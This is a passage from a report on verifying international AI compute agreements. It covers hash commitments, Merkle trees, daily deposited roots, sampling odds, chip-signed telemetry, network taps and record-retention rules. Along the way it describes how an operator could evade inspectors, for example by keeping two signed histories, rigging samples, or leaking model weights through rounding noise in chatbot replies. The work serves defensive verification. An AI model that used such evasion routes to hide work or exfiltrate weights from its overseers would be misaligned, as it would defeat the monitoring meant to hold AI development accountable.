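Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, because an operator could break a rule through several small discrepancies that each look tolerable. At 20% utilization, the invented cluster's remainder was enough for 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of 16-bit training in 60 days. A second period with the same remainder would bring the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵, and a training run can pause and resume from a checkpoint in the next period. The inspector therefore has to carry unexplained chip-hours forward from one period to the next.

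## What would make later changes to a record visible?

The operator in the invented case had three months to rewrite its job history, bill and telemetry before anyone asked for them. If it had already been sending the other state a short fingerprint of those records every day, the other state could have detected the changes. The cryptography for this dates from the early 1990s, runs on ordinary computers and costs almost nothing. However, it can't show whether a record was accurate when the fingerprint was made.

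### From one hash to a million records

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. It has the same length however big the file is, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find a second file with the same hash.

Suppose the operator hashes its job-history entry for "translate-archive" and sends the 32-byte hash to the other state. If the operator later hands over an entry with a different name or user, the other state can hash that entry and see that the two hashes don't match. Cryptographers call the first hash a *commitment* because it ties the operator to the entry's contents without revealing them.

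Hashing keeps the contents secret only if they are hard to guess. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* examines this problem for chatbot replies. A language model picks each token from about 200,000 possibilities, so if every token had its own hash, a table of 200,000 hashes would reveal every reply. A single Bitcoin-mining chip could test all plausible sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so the paper recommends hashing at least ten tokens together. Job entries are also easy to guess, but the operator can add a long random number to each one before hashing it and reveal the number only when it hands over the entry.

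A cluster produces far too many records to send a separate hash for each. One way to combine them is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing entry 500 therefore changes its hash and every later hash, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. But an operator can alter entry 500 and recalculate all the later hashes within seconds, so a chain is useful only if somebody else holds a hash that the operator can't replace.

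In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) used linked hashes to make false dates infeasible, even if a document's author colludes with the time-stamping service. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) applied hash chains to computer logs. In their method, the computer changes its secret key after every entry and deletes the old one, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't forge entries written before the break-in. The method doesn't protect against an operator, who controls the machine from the start and can keep the old keys.

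Chains are also slow to check. To show that the first of a million entries is unchanged, the operator may have to supply a hash for every later entry, or about 32 megabytes. A *Merkle tree* needs much less. With four records, it works like this:

- hash each record, giving *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*;
- hash them in pairs, giving *ab* = H(*a*, *b*) and *cd* = H(*c*, *d*);
- hash the results, giving the root, H(*ab*, *cd*).

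To prove that the third record is in the tree, the operator gives the inspector the record, *d* and *ab*. The inspector hashes the record to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, combines that with *ab*, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A tree of a million records has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof reveals nothing about the other records except a few hashes.

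Stornetta and colleagues (1992) introduced hash trees to time-stamping to reduce the storage and checking it required. Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a tree for logs that keep growing. Whoever keeps such a log can use a short list of hashes to prove that today's version still contains everything in yesterday's.

The invented cluster could store its telemetry as one file per chip per hour, or 240,000 files a day. A day's records, including job entries and bill lines, would probably fit in a tree of a million records. Each tree's root is 32 bytes, so a year of daily roots would take up less than 12 kilobytes.

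### Fixing the date

Like any digital record, a root has no reliable date until an outsider receives it. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, explain that the security of hash-based time-stamping depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. When one state inspects a rival's cluster, the inspector can keep the roots itself. The operator may want to publish them as well, so that the inspector can't lose or misquote them.

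A deposited root shows that the records existed by the date of the deposit. To show that a document did not exist before a certain date, it has to report an event that nobody could have predicted, as Stornetta and coauthors point out. A photograph of a hostage holding today's newspaper, for example, cannot have been taken before today. The inspector could send the operator a random number every morning to include in that day's tree. The operator must then have calculated the root after the number arrived and before the deposit. The readings in the tree could still be old, because the operator can put last month's telemetry next to this morning's number.

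Daily deposits would stop most backfilling. If an operator changed a job's label after the other state asked its question, the entry would no longer match the root deposited on the day the entry was made. A forged job loaded into Slurm from an archive file would not be in any of the old trees. The operator could still change a record before that day's deposit, and if deposits were monthly, it would have up to a month to do so.

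Depositing roots would require honest operators to change how they correct records. Slurm's repair command fills in a missing end time in the existing record, and AWS sometimes revises a finished usage report after granting a credit. Once a root has been deposited, the operator would have to keep the original and add the correction as a new record, or the correction would look like tampering.

The deposits also have to begin before the disputed work. A root that the operator hands over today proves only that the records existed today, so it can't reveal whether the operator had already changed records from the last three months.

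### What a deposit doesn't fix

A deposited root is compatible with several kinds of deception:

| Problem | Why the root doesn't reveal it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | The entry was already false when the operator hashed it | Compare it with evidence that the operator's software didn't write |
| Omitted entry | The tree contains only what the operator put in it | Number the entries, and require one for every chip and hour |
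| Two versions | Each version has its own valid root | Have the operator sign its roots, and have inspectors compare them |
| Lost original | Nobody can recover a record from its hash | Agree in advance that a missing record counts as a failed check |

A hash can reveal later changes to a job name, but it can't show whether the name was accurate in the first place. The hash of the "translate-archive" entry would prove only that an engineer typed that name on that day, so the inspector needs better evidence of what the chips did.

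Numbering the entries reveals only some omissions. If the operator removes entry 731 before the deposit, the gap between 730 and 732 is visible. But a job that staff started outside Slurm never had a number, so omitting it leaves no gap. A stricter rule would require a record for every chip in every hour, even when the chip was idle. The operator of the invented cluster would then have to submit exactly 240,000 records a day, and leaving out a busy chip would make the total fall short. To hide the chip's work, the operator would have to enter a false record, which a power reading or a network log might contradict.

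An operator could also keep two complete histories. It might give one root to the other state and a different root to its own government's regulator. Or it could deposit the two roots with different time-stamping services and later produce whichever history suited it. Every proof would pass, because each history matches its own root.

The remedy is for the operator to sign each root with its date and for the recipients, acting as *witnesses*, to compare what they received. If the agreement allows only one root per day, two different signed roots with the same date would prove that the operator had deceived somebody. Certificate Transparency, which Google started, applies a similar idea to the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Its public logs are Merkle trees, and outsiders can check that a log shows everyone the same history. The roots in an AI agreement contain no business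 secrets, so even rival states could exchange them freely. At least one witness would have to be one that the operator's government doesn't control.

### How many records does an inspector have to check?

Once the operator has deposited a root, the inspector can check a random sample of records, as with the request log. The root fixes every record in advance, so the operator doesn't have to hand over the full list first. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, then:

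chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1% of the records false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as good for a year of records as for a week. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, gives results for other sample sizes:

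| Records checked | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

An inspector is much more likely to find a large violation by sampling chip-hours than by sampling jobs, because a large violation takes up so much of the cluster's time. Suppose the cluster's history contains 50,000 jobs and the only false entry is "translate-archive", which used almost 10% of the chip-hours over three months. Checking 300 random entries would find it only about 0.6% of the time. If the inspector instead picks 30 chip-hours at random and checks the entry covering each one, the chance of finding it is 95%.

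The formula also depends on the inspector recognizing every false record they check. If the inspector misses half of them, the chance of finding one with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Even 10,000 checks won't reveal a false label if the inspector looks only at the job history. Each check has to include something that could expose a lie, such as rerunning part of the job.

Honest records can also fail a check. If a disk fault or software bug spoils one honest record in a thousand, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of hitting at least one failure when nobody has cheated. Cankaya warns that a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a random error caused it. The threat of detection deters operators much less if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. The working paper therefore recommends testing the system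 beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agreeing on how an investigation would proceed, though it doesn't specify the procedure.

### Readings signed by the chip

An inspector could ask for telemetry signed by the chips themselves instead of relying on the operator's software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. The chip creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one with the inspector before any measurements begin. It then signs each measurement with the private key. The inspector can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

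The signature alone leaves several ways to cheat. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* lists three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide before its classifier could be trusted against an operator:

- The monitoring program must read the chip's counters by a route that the operator can't alter. Otherwise, the chip may sign numbers that the operator made up.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key rooted in its hardware, and each message must contain a fresh number to prevent the operator from replaying old readings from permitted work.
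- The machine must check the monitoring program whenever it starts. Otherwise, the operator could replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.

O'Gara and colleagues similarly point out that even if the component that signs the data works perfectly, its output can't be trusted if somebody has corrupted the data it receives. Today's AI chips already count operations and memory accesses to help programmers find faults, but users can reset these counters, which a secure meter would have to prevent.

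The researchers also propose *monotonic counters*, which can only go up and which keep their value when the power is off. Saving the value permanently after every operation would be too slow and would wear out the memory. They suggest saving it at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor to power one last save if the electricity fails.

A counter like this would be more useful to an inspector than months of telemetry. Suppose each chip in the invented cluster signed its total number of operations at the beginning and end of the three months. The inspector could subtract the first total from the second for each chip and add up the results for all 10,000 chips, without guessing utilization or needing the readings in between. If the sum were 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the cluster could not have completed a reportable run in that time. If it were 3 × 10²⁵, the inspector would know how much computing the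 operator had to account for, but not whether it was training.

All 10,000 chips would have to produce signed readings. If 4,000 of them did not, the signatures from the other 6,000 would not show what those 4,000 had done.

The main difficulty is protecting the private key from an operator that has the chip in its own building, because an operator that extracts the key can sign anything. O'Gara and colleagues call a device *tamper-proof* if no relevant attacker could afford to break into it, and *tamper-evident* if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that somebody has. Current chips have protected areas for confidential work, but their designers did not intend them to withstand an untrusted operator with unsupervised physical access. Most research on protective enclosures concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and must shed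 the heat. Redesigning AI chips could also take several years, and meanwhile manufacturers are producing more and more chips without this protection.

### Recording the traffic instead

Cankaya advises researchers to give up on AI chips that two rival states would both trust, or at least to make them a very low priority. One reason is that a saboteur can change how a chip behaves by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Another is that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

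MIRI's design therefore collects its evidence outside the AI chips. Cankaya sums it up as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after":

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines. They hash it and send the inspector only the hashes.
2. A splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the operator the same signal. The operator can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that its secrets aren't leaking. Both sides note when each hash arrived.
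3. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of what it claims each batch of hashes represents.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own building, along with any information needed to repeat the work.
5. At least three separate systems in this set, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the work and check whether it followed the rules. They release a short result only if they agree.

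An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the check immediately. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the manifest may be false or there may have been a technical fault. They also investigate if the isolated systems disagree, and in that case no result leaves the building.

Like a job history, the manifest contains only the operator's claims. But each claim has to account for traffic that the operator didn't choose to record and can't change afterwards. Work that bypasses the scheduler would still create hashes if it sent anything across the monitored boundary. The design therefore handles false and omitted entries better than hashing the operator's own logs does.

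Monitoring a group of chips through network taps works best for inference, because a few hundred chips can serve a model while sending little through the taps except requests, replies and ordinary management traffic. For training, the monitored group might have to include the entire cluster used for the run. The alternative is to tap the links the chips use to exchange results, which carry far more data. Cankaya thinks random sampling of that traffic might be needed to make this practical.

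*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) specifies a device for the boundary of a data center. The device must do more than hash the contents of messages, because an operator could also hide information in how it sends them. For example, a choice between two return addresses or a slight delay can carry one bit. The device would therefore release messages on a fixed schedule and overwrite the parts of each message that the sender could choose freely. It needs random numbers for this, and neither side would accept numbers supplied by the other. So each side commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines them so that neither side can control the result.

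The device makes it harder to get a secretly trained model out, but it can't stop the training. Its biggest weakness is the text of the chatbot's replies. An inspector who reruns a reply has to allow for small rounding differences, which an operator could use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. By the paper's calculation, 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the invented cluster could leak 2 megabits per second and would take about nine days to send out a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage, but they require the operator to record details such as the software version and how many requests each chip processed together.

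### What exists and what it would cost

Nobody has yet built either system. The working paper is a draft that asks readers to point out mistakes, and the traffic paper is a design with some supporting software. Several of the parts exist separately:

| Part | What researchers have built or measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Device at the data-center boundary | A Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second | Any hardware version |
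| Removing hidden messages from network traffic | A reprogrammed network switch that handled links of 100 gigabits per second | A version with its functions fixed in the circuits |
| Exact reruns of inference | Software that reproduces the rounding of one model with 4 billion weights | A version fast enough for routine use |
| Isolated computers for checking | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version for AI that both sides accept |
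| Protection against hidden radio or power-line signals | A survey of possible defences | Equipment cheap enough to install widely |

The simulation is roughly 2,600 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link. Its speed is a poor guide to that of a hardware version, because specialised circuits can hash data much faster than Python. According to the paper's calculations, a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash around 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its capacity. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, and that the parts would be comparatively cheap.

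Storing the hashes and original messages would be affordable even under very pessimistic assumptions. If 100,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second and every token had its own message and hash, a year of hashes would take up 200 petabytes and the messages would take up 1,260 petabytes. The drives for the messages would cost about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Hashing more tokens together would require much less storage.

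Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These targets are based on what companies and governments might accept and are not cost estimates. The system would also need guards, cameras and inspections, because the design fails if the operator can run an extra cable around the taps.

The isolated computers might eventually become unnecessary. As an alternative, the working paper suggests that the operator could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that randomly chosen pieces of inference were correct. One existing system takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow to prove every request, but sampling needs far fewer proofs. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If every proof passed, the inspector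 could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. However, existing proof systems use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has worked out how to make them reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding efficiently.

Operators could start depositing daily roots of their ordinary logs now, without any of this hardware. That would prevent them from rewriting the logs unnoticed later, but an inspector would still need independent evidence that the logs were true when written.

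## Which records should be kept, for how long, and who may read them?

A deposited hash is little use if the operator has deleted the record it was computed from. In the invented case, the operator could honestly reply that it no longer has the telemetry, the job scripts or the log of chatbot requests, because no agreement obliged it to keep them. An agreement that relies on such records must specify what operators have to store, for how long, and how much of it a rival state's inspectors may read.

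### Gaps that nobody intended

Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless a site sets a limit. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual page for the database service's settings, the limit can be set in months, days or hours. Slurm then purges records older than the limit, and it doesn't archive them first unless the administrator has separately turned on archiving.

Sites can easily lose records this way by accident. Huang (2023), in *not enough job data stored in slurm database*, asked SchedMD why a search for jobs from early 2022 had returned nothing. Huang wanted two years of data, but the site's settings purged jobs after 12 months and the archiving option was off. SchedMD's engineer replied that nobody could recover the jobs without some other backup.

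Some sites delete records because the database has become unmanageable. In *enabling job script archival*, a discussion started by DelVento (2023), another administrator, Paul Edmon, said his site's database had once grown so large that it prevented a Slurm upgrade. His staff removed the scripts and environment settings that Slurm had saved with each job. They later resumed storing scripts, and the site now keeps six months of data in its active database.

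Job scripts may be missing more often now that Slurm can delete them while keeping the job entries. Nielsen's *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* advises sites that use the new setting to start with a limit of 2,000 days and lower it gradually.

An inspector can test a claim that a gap in the records is routine by checking old copies of the settings file, which should show when the site introduced the retention limit. A limit introduced the week after the other state asked its question would be suspicious. Slurm also applies a separate limit to usage totals, so an operator that has purged its job records may still have the totals for each account.

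Without a duty to keep records, even an unexplained gap proves little. An agreement can change that only for records made after it takes effect. It should also require operators to stop all automatic deletion as soon as they receive a question. Otherwise, an operator using CloudWatch would lose a day of one-minute readings for each day of negotiation.

### Existing duties stop short of the cluster

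The closest precedent is the rule that nuclear plants must keep their records for five years. In South Africa, the inspectors' conclusion depended on records that this rule did not require the country to keep. If its enrichment plant had kept only the required records, the inspectors might have found nothing from before September 1986.

US export controls and the EU's AI Act also require some records to be kept. Summaries usually give five years for records of export transactions and six months for the logs of high-risk AI systems, but anyone relying on those periods should check them against the current legal texts. The export records cover who bought the chips, and the EU logs cover what a finished AI system did in use, so neither duty is aimed at a cluster's job history.

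The United States came closer when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, providers would also have had to keep certain records and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The industry group i2Coalition, in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their models. Reports based on those certifications would have been no better as evidence than a job name, since the tenant supplies both.

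The reporting duty stemmed from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The identity checks are based on an earlier order from January 2021, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis. But the Department of Commerce doesn't appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as a proposal in a March 2025 copy, and there is no clear sign that it has since been finalized or formally withdrawn.

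Illinois has gone further on audits. Its new Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the only AI law in the country that requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is an earlier text, doesn't mention job histories, cloud bills or telemetry. The audits it requires test whether a developer has published a safety framework, followed it and issued the required reports.

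An auditor might still be able to ask for operational records. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If an auditor suspected that a developer had left a model off its list, the job history would be among the obvious records to check. The developer could object that the audit concerns its safety practices and not its chip-hours, and it is unclear from the bill who would be right. The state might also not see everything the auditor found, because no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper.

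The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments, none of which mentions operational records. The external auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended. To check whether that monitoring covered every training run, an auditor would need a complete list of runs, which the job history could help to provide. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so access will probably vary by company. The accord is also voluntary, and its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, not to a foreign inspector.

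### What storage would cost

Cost is a poor reason for deleting telemetry. Suppose each of the invented cluster's 10,000 chips reports nine counters once a second, at four bytes per reading:

9 × 4 bytes × 10,000 chips × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 11.4 terabytes a year

Time stamps would increase the storage needed, and compression would reduce it. Baker and colleagues use a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, at which a year of readings costs about $540 to store. Three copies of five years' readings would need 86 drives and cost about $7,700. The same calculation uses a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, at which the cluster would earn $7,700 in 23 minutes. Professional storage costs more than bare drives, but even at ten times the price, about four hours of rental would cover it.

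The job history is even smaller. Edmon's six months of data took up about 90 gigabytes before compression, so ten years at that rate would fit on one of those drives. The text of the 50 trillion tokens that the invented chatbot processed in 60 days would take up about 200 terabytes, or $9,000 worth of drives. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs around 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model.

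At 14 bytes per weight, one full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 14 terabytes, more than a year of telemetry from the whole cluster. An operator that saved one every 30 minutes and kept them all would fill 245 petabytes a year. The drives would cost about $11 million, or 6% of what the chips could earn in rent.

The operator needs to keep only some of its checkpoints. It could deposit a hash of each checkpoint when it saves the file, and the inspector could later choose at random which files the operator must keep. This extends an idea that Baker and colleagues suggest for usage data. The inspector should choose neighbouring pairs, because proof-of-learning needs them. For the trillion-weight model, one pair a week would take up about 1.5 petabytes a year, or roughly $66,000 worth of drives. This would help check declared training, but an operator hiding a run wouldn't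 deposit that run's hashes.

### What the records would give away

Operators' records contain commercially sensitive information, which is a better reason than cost for refusing to share them. A job history shows how many chips each project gets, when a large run began and how often it failed, which could help a competitor guess when the next model will appear. Bills identify customers, and checkpoint sizes roughly indicate a model's size. Classifiers like the one Heim and colleagues cited can use telemetry to tell model designs apart, so readings detailed enough to expose hidden training might also help a rival work out how a model is built.

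Some operators already share their job histories quite widely. According to SchedMD, Slurm lets every user see everyone else's records unless the site restricts this. Sharing records with colleagues is different from showing them to foreign inspectors, but an operator that never changed the default would struggle to argue that it keeps its job history secret.

What users type is a harder problem. Baker and colleagues point out that prompts can contain medical data or classified intelligence, and that simply storing them creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data-protection rules. Some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data stored at all. The working paper lists five ways to reduce the risk, which an agreement could combine:

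| Option | Difficulty for an inspector |
|---|---|
| Accept small customers' word about their own data | They may not notice that a smaller model than declared answered them |
| Let customers keep their own logs | This suits large organisations better than individuals |
| Delete the data after a short time, perhaps days | Nothing remains if the question comes months later |
| Encrypt the data and store it securely, perhaps in the customer's own country | The inspector may need that country's help |
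| Keep only a random sample | The operator may be able to rig the sample |

The difficulties with short storage and with storage in another country are inferences, and the other three come from Baker and colleagues.

An operator could rig a sample by altering the data that determines which records are kept. Suppose the rule is to keep every request whose hash begins with certain digits, and the hash covers the prompt, the model and the model's numerical outputs. The operator could make tiny changes to those outputs until the hash had the digits it wanted, and so choose which requests to keep. Exact reruns would catch the larger changes. Baker and colleagues think it would be more practical for the operator to hand over hashes of all the data and for the inspector to choose from them blindly. They also warn that an operator might change its behaviour if it learned the choices while the work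 was still running, so the inspector should wait until the operator has deposited that day's root.

Deleting text within days works only if inspections are continuous. The inspector could choose a sample each day, have the operator rerun it that week, and then allow the operator to delete all the text from that day. In the invented case, the question came after three months, and an operator following this rule would already have deleted the text from most of that period.

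### Reading without copying

An operator can store records without sending them abroad. It can send only hashes and later disclose the few records the inspector picks. Inspectors could also read those records inside the operator's building. The Illinois bill is a possible model because it lets developers require on-site review and restrict auditors from taking notes, making copies or removing materials. South Africa likewise kept its original records in the country and let inspectors take samples for testing.

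A program that both sides had checked could read even more on the inspector's behalf. Baker and colleagues say that a compliance test could output a single yes or no to limit what it leaks, and warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. For compute accounting, the program could read the complete job history and report only the number of unexplained chip-hours, without showing the inspector any job names.

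Confidentiality also depends on who the inspector works for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Under treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time. If an agreement between the United States and China followed this pattern, Chinese officials would inspect American companies' records and American officials would inspect Chinese companies' records.

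International inspectors would have less direct interest in a company's secrets, but they might be hard to retain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A competitor could hire an inspector who had read the records of a company's computing jobs, so an agreement would probably need a waiting period before inspectors could join the industry.

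Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous remote monitoring, including power-grid data and voluntary telemetry, with site visits when something looks wrong. Sending daily hashes and a reading of the site's total power abroad would serve much the same purpose as sending raw telemetry, and would reveal less. The researchers also want unusual computing to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. An agreement could apply this to records by setting a threshold of unexplained chip-hours above which the inspector may read individual entries.

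### A minimum set of records

No published standard lists the records that an AI cluster should keep for inspectors. The table below is a proposal for clusters with thousands of chips. All the retention periods and deposit intervals are inferences. The last column gives the basis for the level of detail.

| Record | Level of detail | Keep for | Deposit hashes | Basis for the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
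| Job history | Every job, with its script; corrections as new entries | Life of the agreement | Daily | Slurm's standard fields and optional script |
| Chip ledger | One line per chip per hour, even when idle | Life of the agreement | Daily | Inference from the need to account for all chip time |
| Bills | Usage lines, invoices and payments, including internal charges | Life of the agreement | Daily for usage, monthly for the rest | AWS and FOCUS formats; internal charges are an inference |
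| Chip telemetry | Nine counters, once a second | Five years | Daily | Rahman and Tajdari's classifier |
| Site power | Two readings a second | Five years | Daily | Kimpson, Baker and Graham's detector |
| Checkpoints | A hash of every file; random neighbouring pairs; final weights | Hashes for the life of the agreement, files for five years | At each save | Jia and colleagues for the pairs; the rest is an inference |
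| Request log | Time, length and model for every request; text for a random sample | Five years; text until the inspector has checked it | Daily | Baker and colleagues for the sample; the rest is an inference |
| System changes | Software installed, restarts, repairs and requests to the job database | Life of the agreement | Daily | Inference; Slurm can log the requests |

Keeping records for five years allows for slow investigations. If a training run lasted 18 months (about the longest that Seferis and Fist expect), the other state noticed three months after it ended, and the two sides then argued for a year, the argument would end a little under three years after the run began. The job history, bills and records of system changes take up so little space that operators could keep them for much longer, and South Africa's records show why that might be useful.

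The log of system changes is easy to overlook. Slurm's database service has an optional setting that records the user, network address and type of every request it receives. This could show who changed a job's label and when. It would not show changes made directly in the underlying database, but daily deposits would reveal those.

### Should missing records count against the operator?

Without a penalty for losing records, an operator that had broken the rules would do best to lose them. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach. But treating every gap in the records this way would punish operators that made the same mistake as Huang's site.

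A fairer rule would treat the chip time covered by a missing record as unexplained. Losing every record for one day would add 240,000 chip-hours to the invented cluster's remainder. A reportable run needs about 3.5 million chip-hours with 8-bit numbers, so the operator could lose 14 days of records before the gap alone was large enough to hide a run. The inspector would have to carry lost days forward from one period to the next, because otherwise the operator could deliberately lose two weeks of records in each period. If only the telemetry was missing, a rerun of the job and the customer's copies might still explain some of the time.

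The pattern of the gaps also matters. If random faults destroy one day's records in every hundred, there is a 19% chance that at least one day of a 21-day job will be missing. An archive missing only those 21 days would be much harder to explain, although a single failed drive could wipe out several weeks of records. An operator that reported the loss when it happened would be more believable than one that discovered it after the inspector asked.

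A fine alone might not be enough of a deterrent. The Illinois bill caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which the invented cluster would earn in 50 hours at $2 per chip-hour. Adding the lost time to the unexplained remainder would be a stronger deterrent, because it could lead to an inspection that the operator couldn't pay to avoid.

In the invented case, no duty to keep records applied during the disputed three months, so the other state can't infer much from missing telemetry or scripts. But it can reasonably expect the operator to have kept records for its own purposes. At $2 per chip-hour, the translation job would have cost the publisher about $4.1 million, and few companies would lose the contract and the invoice for a sale of that size within three months.
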